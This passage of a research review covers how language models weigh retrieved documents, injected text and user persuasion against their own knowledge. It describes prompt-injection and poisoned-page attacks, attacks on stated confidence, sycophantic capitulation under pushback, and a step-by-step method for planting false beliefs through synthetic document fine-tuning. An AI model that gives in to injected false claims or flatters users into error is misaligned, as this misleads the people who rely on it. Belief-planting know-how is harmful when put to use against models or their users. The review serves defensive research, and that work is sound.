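Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, separated these influences more carefully. They gave models questions along with facts from a database and changed only the facts, so the model's own knowledge about each question stayed the same. In the first version, the facts led to the right answer. In the second, the link to the answer was missing, in the third it was false, and in the fourth the true and false links appeared together.

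Being able to answer a question correctly gave the models little protection by itself. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer without any context, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time when the prompt contained false facts, although the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B did so 12.0% of the time.

The method has the model write short notes from its own knowledge six times before it answers, because a model's guesses tend to vary more between runs than facts it has learned. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then reads the notes alongside the document, which is left unchanged, with wording that reflects each note's estimated reliability. With the notes, Qwen's share of correct answers on the same questions rose from 8.2% to 67.0%, and Llama's rose from 12.0%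 to 32.2%.

To find out how much the confidence estimates contributed, Pham and Tran removed parts of the system. They scored it by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, counting abstentions as zero. Without the notes, the score fell by 21.7 points for Qwen and 14.4 for Llama. When they kept the notes but presented them all with the same high confidence, it fell by 7.1 and 9.3 points. This second comparison tests the effect of the confidence estimates quite directly, because nothing else in the notes changes. However, the confidence came from a separate network trained on labelled facts, so the result doesn't show that a model's untrained sense of its own uncertainty would work as well.

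Good confidence estimates still don't settle how far to trust a document, since this also depends on how often documents are right. Suppose a share π of documents are right. A method that never takes this share into account has the average score

S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(false documents)

If it scores 65 on right documents and −65 on false ones, it averages 52 when 90% of the documents are right, zero when half are, and −52 when only 10% are. Pham and Tran therefore let the operator of the system state π. The method then adjusts the odds of every answer that comes from the document:

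odds after = odds before × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of correct documents during training, 25%. If the system had given the document's answer a 30% chance of being correct and the operator states that 75% of documents are correct, the odds rise ninefold and the chance becomes 79%.

When the stated share of right documents matched the true share, the method beat its best competitor by up to 26 points on collections with many false documents. It never did significantly worse, even as that share approached 100%, so its extra resistance to false documents didn't reduce its adoption of correct ones. But someone has to know the share, and an attacker who plants pages changes it, possibly for a single topic that the operator isn't watching.

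The confidence estimates also transferred poorly. On the ClashEval questions, the part of the system that makes the final choice gave its answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the method scored 2.0, while ordinary reading of the document scored 11.4. Qwen was wrong on 60% of these questions on its own, and making better use of a model's knowledge can't help where it has little.

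#### Disagreement is a poor substitute

It is easier to measure how much a document changes a model's answer than to estimate whether the document or the model is right. AdaCAD, one of the methods that Pham and Tran tested, measures this change by comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the document. The more they differ, the more strongly it pushes the answer towards the document.

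On false documents, however, the average difference was almost the same whether Llama's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The difference could therefore reveal a conflict between Llama's answer and the document, but not which was correct. When Llama knew the answer and the document was false, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% of the time with ordinary reading, where it abstained more often. When the documents were correct, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method because it pushed Llama toward the right answer.

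#### Stating both answers without a confidence figure

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a method that asks the model to lay out the conflict between a document and its own knowledge instead of using confidence figures. The model first gives the answer that the document supports, then the answer from its own knowledge. It compares the two, identifies the claim on which they disagree, and judges whether that claim fits established facts before giving its final answer.

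On questions with altered documents, this method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. With unaltered documents, accuracy fell by slightly more, from 84.9% to 67.2%. With only an instruction to override the document when it conflicts with established facts, the model reached 73.5% on the altered documents, so this warning accounts for much of the gain.

The model gives its "own" answer with the document in the prompt, so the document may have influenced that answer too. Pham and Tran's notes differ only in degree, since they also refer to facts in the document, but Pham and Tran checked the model's knowledge separately, without any context. The altered documents also kept some useful evidence. Gemini got 44.7% right without a document and 63.0% with an altered one, so the scores measure reading skill as well as resistance.

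Chen and colleagues then tested whether the written comparison controlled the answer. When they replaced it with a statement that there was no conflict and that the document deserved full trust, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same change barely affected three Claude models, whose accuracy had risen by 2 to 5 points with the method. Something other than the written comparison may therefore have caused their gains.

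### The same conflict in different tasks

All these methods assume that the model should give the true answer. But a user may want to know what a document claims, what the model knows, or both. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the conflict between the document and the model's knowledge the same. They counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it consistently across several rewordings of the question and rejected the alternative.

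In one task, the instructions told the model to rely on its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7 when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8 when the contradicting passage was implausible. In a second task, the instructions told the model to use only the passage, and it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones it agreed with. The model relied too much on the passage in the first task and too little in the second. The rate at which it wrongly adopts a passage's claims measures only the first error, and increasing its trust in documents generally would improve its results in the second task but worsen them in the first.

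Sun and colleagues found the same problem even when they looked only at questions on which the models were highly confident. Adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's belief made models rely more on the passage, which helped on tasks that required using the passage and hurt on tasks that required the model's own knowledge.

The plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one defensible answer. Switching to the passage's answer therefore violated the instructions but was not always a factual error. The implausible passages are closer to planted misinformation, and GPT-5.2 resisted them much better.

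### Whether uncertainty reveals tampering

A model that accepts false material could still protect its user if its uncertainty rose noticeably. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) tested this with an attacker who intercepts the user's question, for example through a malicious browser extension, and adds text to it before it reaches the model. They asked each of seven models only questions it had answered correctly without an attack.

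One attack instructed the model to answer wrongly. It caused failures on 55% of the questions on average, and on 85% for GPT-4o mini, the most vulnerable model. These figures are weak evidence about belief, since a model that can answer correctly may still follow the instruction. The second attack added a false statement about the topic and caused failures on 43% of the questions. The third added an unrelated statement and caused failures on 26%, so distraction alone caused some of the failures.

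The false statement affected some models much more than others. Averaged over the three question sets, GPT-4o kept about 83% of its correct answers whether the prompt contained the false statement or the unrelated one. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, kept 70% with the unrelated statement but only 30% with the false one.

#### Why a false claim can leave a model certain

The instruction to answer wrongly made models much less certain of their wording. Fastowski and colleagues measured this partly with perplexity, which is 1 when a model gives every word of its answer a probability of 100% and rises as those probabilities fall. On one question set, GPT-4o mini had a perplexity of 1.07 without an attack, 1.48 with the instruction and only 1.08 with the false statement. The false statement made Phi-3.5-mini more certain. On another question set, Phi-3.5-mini kept only 31% of its right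 answers after seeing the false statement, while the average entropy of its word probabilities fell from 0.35 to 0.26.

A likely reason is that an instruction to be wrong leaves many answers open, while a false statement supplies one. Suppose a model has to choose among four wrong answers and nothing favours any of them. Each gets 25%, and the entropy is

H = −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39

If a document names one of them, the model might assign that answer a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. This lowers the entropy to about 0.17, so the model looks far more certain even though it is just as wrong.

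Even a model that reasons well about evidence should become more confident in a false claim if it mistakes its source for a reliable one.

Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers to detect attacks from the uncertainty of the answers. Classifiers trained for a single known attack reached an average AUROC of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated one. A general classifier for all three attacks reached only 0.59, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. They attribute the lower score to the different levels of uncertainty that the attacks produce.

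Even the good results may overstate how well uncertainty detects tampering. The researchers had removed the questions that the models got wrong without an attack, so all the unattacked answers in the test were correct. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting wrong answers in general. In real use, such a classifier would also flag ordinary mistakes, which can be useful to a reader but doesn't show that someone has tampered with the input.

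### Well-calibrated models on poisoned web pages

In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models that were already well calibrated. These models choose an action and return a probability for it without writing out any reasoning. The company TypeSafe AI trains one of them, Jev, specifically so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

In each of the 1,440 tasks, the model had to click the correct button on a web page, based on a simple calculation from records on the page. In the poisoned versions, a comment on the page gave either a false result or a false account of what the records meant. The records stayed the same, so a model could always work out the correct answer.

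| Model | Clean ECE | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, false result | ECE, false result | Accuracy, false account | ECE, false account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 1.7% | 96.5% | 80.5% | 6.9% | 27.2% | 52.8% |
| Jev 1.13 | 2.2% | 94.8% | 36.8% | 47.2% | 36.6% | 41.1% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 3.3% | 93.6% | 43.0% | 46.9% | 40.4% | 38.6% |
| Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | 3.4% | 79.0% | 33.8% | 45.7% | 45.0% | 11.8% |

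The study measured calibration and resistance in the same models, and good calibration on clean pages did not guarantee resistance. The order reversed with the false account of the records, and the best-calibrated model did worst. This doesn't mean calibration was harmful, because there are only four models, two of them are versions of the same product, and the better-calibrated ones were also more accurate on clean pages.

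Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model skilled enough to calculate reliably will also do so from false premises. The false accounts worked best on easy tasks, while false results worked best on hard tasks, where the model couldn't easily check them and the comment offered a shortcut.

#### Why a stricter threshold doesn't help

A common safeguard is to accept a model's decision only if its confidence is above some threshold. Many wrong decisions on the poisoned pages passed this check. When a false result made Jev 1.13 change a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer had at least 80% confidence in 75% of cases. For the false account of the records, the share was 67%.

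Raising the threshold further could increase the share of errors among the accepted decisions. Suppose a model makes 40 right decisions with 85% confidence and 60 wrong ones with 95%. With a threshold of 80%, all 100 are accepted and 60% of them are wrong. With a threshold of 90%, only the 60 wrong ones are accepted. The real results were less extreme, but the share of errors did sometimes rise with the threshold.

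Across the models and both types of poison, the attack lowered the probability of the right action in 87% to 99% of the tasks that a model had solved on the clean page. But detecting this drop requires comparing the poisoned page with the clean one, which a user who meets a poisoned page doesn't have.

#### Instructions and short reasoning

Telling the models to ignore outside comments cut the share of successful attacks on Jev 1.13 from 62% to 10%. The instruction would be a bad general rule, because many tasks, such as summarising a forum discussion, depend on what other people wrote. None of the test pages required the model to use a comment, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models adopt comments when they should.

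Telling the models to weigh the comment carefully against the records had mixed effects. For Jev 1.13, the success rate fell from 62% to 44% for attacks with a false result, but rose from 61% to 67% for attacks with a false account of the records. An instruction to consider a claim can lead a model to use that claim in its calculation.

Switching to a chat model that reasons before it answers helped much more. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base model, on 48 of the tasks, using the instruction to weigh the comment. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time against Luna Decisions, 20% against GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, and 4% against GPT-6 Luna with a short reasoning step averaging about 28 tokens. Much of the improvement came from the change of model version and the rest from the reasoning. With both changes, accuracy on the poisoned pages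 rose from 38.5% to 95.8%, and the average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

The model could check its reasoning against the correct records because they were in the prompt. But a model that reads a false claim about the world may have only its own memory to check the claim against. This result is therefore better evidence that checking protects a model than that knowing its own uncertainty does.

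### Attacks on the confidence estimate

If a system uses confidence to decide what to believe, an attacker can target the confidence itself. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on the confidence that models state as percentages in their responses. Their attacks changed the prompt in ways meant to preserve the question's meaning, or added text that gave no evidence about the answer. The attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%, although the typical drop was much smaller, and often changed the answers too. Most of the defences tested were ineffective or made things worse. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, so newer models may be more stable.

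Obadinma and Zhu did not combine these attacks with false documents, but the attacks could make a rule-based system accept one. Suppose a system keeps the model's own answer only when the model's stated confidence is above 50%, and the model is 60% confident that cakes bake at 350°F. An attacker who lowers that confidence to 45% gets the system to accept a page that says 450°F, without making the page more convincing.

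## Experiments with persuasion in conversation

In conversation, a user can repeat a false claim, invent new evidence for it and react to the model's replies. Some researchers have used such conversations to manipulate a model's confidence, or at least the confidence it reports, and see whether it then keeps its correct answers. This is closer to a causal test than comparing different models is.

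*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight recent models almost always held on to well-established facts under every kind of pressure tested. On puzzles, they gave in more often when it took more clues to refute the user's answer. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), models answering short factual questions are persuaded almost entirely by the answer the user states, and hardly at all by the user's disagreement. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and false counter-claims changed between 15% and 34%. The experiments on confidence mostly used older and smaller models, which often give in much more easily.

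### Asking a model how confident it is

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang and colleagues tested whether asking a model for a confidence score helps it resist persuasion. They used six models and 1,236 yes-or-no questions: 420 about general facts, 368 about medical research, and 448 about whether a short text is implicitly hateful. To avoid unclear questions, they kept only those that GPT-4o answered with a probability of at least 95%.

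Each conversation had up to four persuasive turns. The user first stated the false answer as a belief, then either repeated it or backed it with invented arguments, expert endorsements or emotional appeals, all written by GPT-4o. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again in a check that they left out of the conversation. This check can detect when a model rejects a claim in its reply but still changes its answer. The researchers also repeated the conversations with six added tactics, such as a note that gave the user a supervisor's authority or a system prompt that gave the model low self-esteem.

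In a second version of the experiment, the model had to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with its answer. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that survived all four turns with no added tactic, first without the score and then with it:

| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84% → 83% | 43% → 43% | 88% → 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% → 29% | 13% → 11% | 7% → 8% |
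| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% → 7% | 2% → 5% | 5% → 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% → 45% | 5% → 28% | 45% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% → 53% | 29% → 25% | 61% → 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72% → 58% | 28% → 16% | 21% → 9% |

(For Qwen 2.5 72B, the paper gives lower figures elsewhere, but they also show a fall.)

Asking models for a confidence score reduced the share of answers that survived persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, averaged over the six added tactics. These results are more mixed than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that asking for confidence makes models more vulnerable. The largest drops were on hate speech, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. On facts and medicine, asking for the score made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini and helped Mistral 7B a great deal.

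GPT-4o mini became much more vulnerable on general facts when the confidence score accompanied certain tactics. With the note about authority, the share of beliefs that survived fell from 83% to 40%, and with a system prompt about confirmation bias it fell from 85% to 36%. But the score didn't always weaken beliefs. When the researchers combined the most effective tactics of each type, the score raised the surviving share in 12 of 15 combinations, usually by less than five points.

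In one transcript, GPT-4o mini first says that the elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are immortal. When the user points out that elves can die in battle, the model switches to "no" with a confidence of 4, which rises to 5 after another similar argument. The dataset counts this as a false belief held with full confidence, but the user is right about the books, and the dispute is largely about what "immortal" means.

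The experiment also doesn't test metacognitive accuracy. Asking a model for a confidence score doesn't make its confidence more accurate, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They never offered the models a valid correction either.

### Why a confidence score might weaken an answer

Huang and colleagues suggest three explanations. Asking for a score may expose otherwise hidden uncertainty. The score may be a surface signal with little connection to whatever keeps the answer stable. Or it may be an extra task that interferes. They also describe confidence as declining from turn to turn until the answer changes, which would fit the first explanation.

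Their data only partly support this gradual decline. About 62% of the answers that changed did so after the first persuasive turn, before any gradual decline could appear. Among answers that changed on the third turn, average confidence had fallen over the first two turns for GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 72B. It had risen for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 3.97 to 4.25, and ended about where it started for the two Llama models. Mistral's confidence also fell, from 4.91 to 4.47, on answers it never changed.

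In four of the six models, answers that survived had started with higher confidence on average, which suggests that the scores had some connection to stability in those models. GPT-4o mini's surviving answers had started at 4.56, compared with 4.20 for those that changed on the first turn. The relationship was reversed in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen's surviving answers had started at 2.85, compared with 4.01 for those that changed on the first turn. The study had no control condition in which models reported an unrelated number, so the extra-task explanation remains open.

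The fault may also lie in how models update on advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models were biased towards their own initial answers, which raised their confidence and made them reluctant to change. But they also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, which departs from Bayes' rule. A model that does this could abandon a correct answer even if its initial confidence was accurate.

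The metacognition survey by Liu and colleagues does not report gains in resistance to persuasion, although a summary by DAIR.AI Academy says it does. In the survey's passage on persuasion, Liu and colleagues call research on the question limited, cite only the experiment by Huang and colleagues as evidence on language models, and report that confidence prompting can increase vulnerability. They add that other prompts or training methods might give a different result.

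### What pushback does to calibration

A model's calibration can change during a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from three datasets and then challenged its answers. They drew each challenge at random from eight messages that gave no evidence, including "Are you certain about that?", an insult, a claim that most people would disagree, and a suggestion of another answer.

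They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. After one challenge, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on the three datasets, because the model became overconfident. Many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In about 24% of the conversations where confidence rose after the challenge, the answer had changed from right to wrong. A good calibration score on single questions is therefore weak evidence that the same model is well calibrated under pressure.

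### A calibrator outside the model

To repair this, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe called MTCal, which estimates confidence from the language model's internal activations. The language model itself stays the same. They couldn't train the probe on ECE directly, because sorting answers into groups is not a smooth operation that training can follow. Instead, they sorted the answers from each turn by the model's original confidence and gave every answer in a group the same target:

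target = correct answers in the group at that turn / all answers in the group at that turn

The training loss is the squared difference between this target and the probe's output. Suppose 50 first-turn answers have an original confidence between 80% and 90%, and 42 of them are right. Their target is 84%. If only 20 of the 50 answers in the same range are right after a challenge, their target is 40%. The probe therefore learns to output a lower confidence after a user has pushed back, even when the original confidence is the same.

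On TriviaQA, MTCal cut the expected calibration error at the second turn from 26.4% to 2.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 33.4% to 3.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 15.5% to 9.2% for Gemma 2 9B. A version that pooled all turns left Llama's calibration error at 21.3%, so the separate targets for each turn mattered. A probe trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other two datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

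However, right and wrong answers in the same group share a target, so the probe can reach a low ECE without telling them apart. Llama's Brier score on TriviaQA, which also depends on separating right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.22 to 0.20 over all turns. This suggests MTCal mostly corrected the general level of confidence.

#### Using the probe to choose words

A better confidence figure doesn't change the answer by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore added ConfChat, a rule for choosing each token. It takes the five most probable tokens and scores them with

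score = 0.4 × probability + 0.6 × confidence from MTCal

After the first turn, ConfChat also uses the candidates and scores from that turn. If a token is a candidate in both turns, ConfChat adds its two scores. It then selects the token with the highest total.

In the earlier cake example, suppose each temperature is one token, and 350°F has a probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8 on the first turn, for a score of 0.84. The user then insists on 450°F. The probability of 350°F drops to 0.3 and its confidence to 0.7, for a score of 0.54 and a total of 1.38. If 450°F now has a probability of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.4, it scores 0.48. That is also its total, because it wasn't a candidate on the first turn. The model keeps 350°F because its total is higher.

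The same rule can block a valid correction. Suppose the model starts with a wrong answer that scores 0.84, and a good correction then raises the right answer to a probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, which also gives a score of 0.84. The wrong answer would win if it was still among the current candidates and the right answer wasn't a first-turn candidate.

ConfChat kept accuracy fairly stable over five turns. It did better than both a prompt warning the model about malicious users and a method that writes the model's computed confidence into the conversation. Writing in the confidence also worked better than the warning, which suggests that giving a model a confidence figure can help even where asking it for one does not.

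It is harder to say how much of ConfChat's benefit came from calibration, since adding the first-turn scores would favour the original answer even with a poor probe. Only the confidence term can have an effect on the first turn, where accuracy rose by just 1.3% on average. The challenges contained no valid evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how many good corrections the rule would reject.

#### How this differs from self-knowledge

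MTCal learned from 800 questions per dataset, with another model checking the answers against known correct ones. The probe stores what MTCal learned about Llama's reliability, and Llama can't use it without ConfChat. On its own, Llama remains as poorly calibrated and as easy to persuade as before. The result shows that Llama's activations contain useful information about its reliability and that an outside system can act on it. It doesn't show whether a model that had this knowledge itself would use it to resist persuasion.

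A firmly planted belief could also mislead the probe. In one example, the model names Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster and repeats this through two objections, while MTCal's confidence rises from 65% to 75%. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, confidence drops to 44%. The probe apparently treats persistence as a sign of correctness. This is reasonable for ordinary knowledge, but it could raise the probe's confidence in a falsehood the model had learned firmly in training.

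### Misleading and corrective pressure

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD that can separate good judgement from stubbornness, which neither of the two studies above can do. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user argues for a wrong option over three turns, and if it answers wrongly, the user argues for the right one. Both kinds of argument use the same seven techniques, from plain repetition to appeals to evidence, authority or emotion.

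The two acceptance rates need to be read together. As *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out, a model that concedes less often lowers both. It combines them using signal detection theory, whose standard measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of valid corrections accepted) − z(share of false corrections accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that a model accepts valid and false corrections equally often. The last column below applies this formula to Tan and colleagues' results on professional and academic questions:

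| Model | False corrections accepted | Valid corrections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 96% | 1.24 |
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 98% | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 88% | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 83% | 95% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 95% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 98% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 0.41 |

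GPT-4o kept the largest share of its right answers, but GPT-4o mini distinguished slightly better between valid and false corrections. Part of GPT-4o's apparent advantage is therefore a general reluctance to change its answers. Tan and colleagues see a trend towards sycophancy in newer open models, and Qwen2.5 accepted many more false corrections than Qwen2. But Qwen2.5 also accepted more valid corrections, and its higher d′ means that it distinguished better between the two kinds. These differences in d′ are rough, because d′ is very sensitive to small changes when a rate is close to 100%.

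Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy was only 27% after misleading persuasion, but this is a share of all questions. The model had answered just 56% correctly at the start, so it kept about half of its right answers.

The quality of an argument seemed to make little difference to the seven open models. Across the study's two datasets, repeating the false answer overturned 76% of their right answers, logical arguments 73%, and emotional appeals 66%. For the two GPT models, appeals to evidence raised the share from 32% to 41%. A more capable model may therefore be harder to persuade overall but more responsive to a well-constructed false argument.

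On safety questions, where the correct option is the harmless one, GPT-4o accepted only 12% of the misleading arguments but also only 26% of the valid corrections. Five of the seven open models accepted misleading arguments more often than valid ones.

Models that differ widely in their resistance to pressure can be similarly open to evidence. Ma and colleagues measured both traits in four models before changing any of them. Qwen3 gave up a correct answer under unsupported pressure 17% of the time, compared with 50% to 74% for the other three. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers when they received genuine evidence. The correction rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the same evidence appeared as the user's own claim. None of this shows what role metacognition plays, because neither Ma and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues compared these rates with the models'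 calibration.

### Training models to resist persuasion

Training can target resistance directly, without improving a model's sense of its own uncertainty. Huang and colleagues gave each of their six models 400 examples of persuasion that had worked on it. The training response names the rhetorical tactic, explains that it doesn't change the facts, and repeats the correct answer. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that simply told the model to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. On other questions where persuasion had worked in at least one condition, the models kept the following shares of their correct answers:

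| Model | No protection | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 25% | 12% |

Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly for GPT-4o mini but barely at all for the Llama models, which responded better to a sentence in the prompt. The comparison between models is uncertain because the researchers trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the Llama models with a method that adjusts only a small number of added weights.

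Every training example ended with the model keeping its answer, so the near-perfect score could reflect stubbornness. Tan and colleagues show how large this problem can be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer one of each pair. One version learned only to reject misleading arguments. The other, which they call holistic, also learned to accept valid corrections. On the professional and academic questions, the results were:

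| Training | False corrections accepted | Valid corrections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 0.41 |
| Rejection only | 7% | 14% | 0.44 |
| Holistic | 74% | 89% | 0.62 |

The rejection-only version was very good at rejecting false corrections, but its discrimination (d′) hardly changed, which means that it had learned to refuse corrections in general. Holistic training improved discrimination modestly. It worked much better on safety questions, where the model's acceptance of misleading arguments fell from 94% to 14%, while its acceptance of valid corrections fell only from 72% to 70%.

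Holistic training is therefore an alternative to metacognition, at least for arguments like those in training. But it helped only a little on factual questions, where a model needs to know which of its answers are reliable. Nobody has yet tested whether adding better confidence estimates to holistic training would help on those questions.

### Instruction tuning and outside correction

Better calibration could come with less openness to correction. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 500 school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.28, compared with 0.65 for the base model. Cataneo then added an outside confidence estimate, such as 25%, to the prompt and asked the model to report its own confidence.

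The tuned model reported the outside estimate when the prompt ordered it to. When the prompt only asked how confident it was, the model reported 65% on average after a low outside estimate of 25%, and its reports had almost no correlation with the outside estimates (0.04). Cataneo concludes that instruction tuning improves calibration but makes a model ignore outside safety signals in natural conversation.

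The comparison doesn't establish this. The table of results for low estimates has no figure for the base model in natural conversation. When the prompt asked for the lower of two confidence values, the tuned model followed the outside estimate closely, while the base model reported 90% instead of 27%. Each problem also came with low, medium and high estimates in turn, so the estimates didn't indicate whether the answer was right, and a model with good judgement would have reason to ignore them. The result is only indirect evidence about misinformation because the signal was always a confidence figure, never a correction of the answer.

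*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests for a link in the opposite direction by training Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers and then measuring its calibration. Calibration got worse, especially for high-confidence answers, but the change was not statistically significant. The training also rewarded expressions of certainty whether or not the answer was right, so even a clear effect would not have shown that agreeing with falsehoods alone damages calibration.

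## Experiments that plant false facts by fine-tuning

A model can still fall back on its knowledge when a user only argues with it, but fine-tuning can overwrite that knowledge. Researchers have planted false facts this way and then pressed the models to find the error. They did not measure each model's metacognitive accuracy beforehand, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether it protects a model. The experiments do show what a model would have to notice, and whether noticing it helps.

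### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Slocum and colleagues start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true, including supporting background and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, it helps to specify whether the length of a year changes. A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once. At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

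Each document begins with a short fixed tag. Training then uses the same objective as pretraining, which for a document with tokens x₁ to x_T is to minimise

L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model learns what to write after the tag but not to write the tag itself. When the training mix lacked the tag and the ordinary web pages, models tended to mention the planted fact in answers to loosely related questions.

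Models usually adopted the false claims after fine-tuning on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, although the same number would make up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more alike while keeping their number at 40,000, the models still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied it less in other tasks.

The method also has good uses. Anthropic uses it to align its Claude models, training them on documents that fit the constitution it has written for them. A model that resisted all such documents would also resist this training.

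### Four classes of claim and three tests

The 24 false claims fall into four classes by how much the model already knows that contradicts them. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date its original training data end.

| Class | Example of a false claim | Existing knowledge against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
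| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Slocum and colleagues measure the depth of a planted belief in three ways. They test generality, or whether the model applies the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One such task asks for a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They test robustness, or whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and challenge. They also compare the model's internal activations for the planted claim with those for ordinary knowledge.

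Generality alone is weak evidence that a model believes a false claim, because a model with the claim only in its prompt also did well on tests of generality. A model might act as if the claim were true without believing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuned models might do this too, and that a belief may appear in one context but not in another.

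To check whether the fine-tuned model was only role-playing, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It then gave the false answer to direct questions, but much less often when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They also used scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer far less often than the fine-tuned one. At least for these claims, the fine-tuned model was doing more than following an instruction to pretend.

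### Pressing the model to find the error

Telling the fine-tuned model in one system prompt that it had just been trained on something false, and should answer from common sense and first principles, only slightly reduced its use of the planted claims. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights protections from the state constitution. A model trained on the opposite outcome cited "verified information" that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the false outcome appeared only in its prompt, the model correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment.

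The instruction assumes that the model has another belief to report, and the fine-tuned model may have had none.

Asking the models to criticise a text containing the false claim helped mainly with the egregious claims. The Kansas model quibbled about whether the courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. The model must have retained some knowledge of the correct law, but whether it used that knowledge depended on the type of question. In some cases, criticism worked better when the researchers said that another model had written the text.

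To test longer reasoning, Slocum and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to imagine spending up to a full working day on it. They also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens, up to about 1,200, after which it began to repeat itself. Across the six claims tested, the model changed its position while reasoning at most 10% of the time. These changes were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. They note that reasoning training may not have taught these models to question firmly held beliefs, though future training could.

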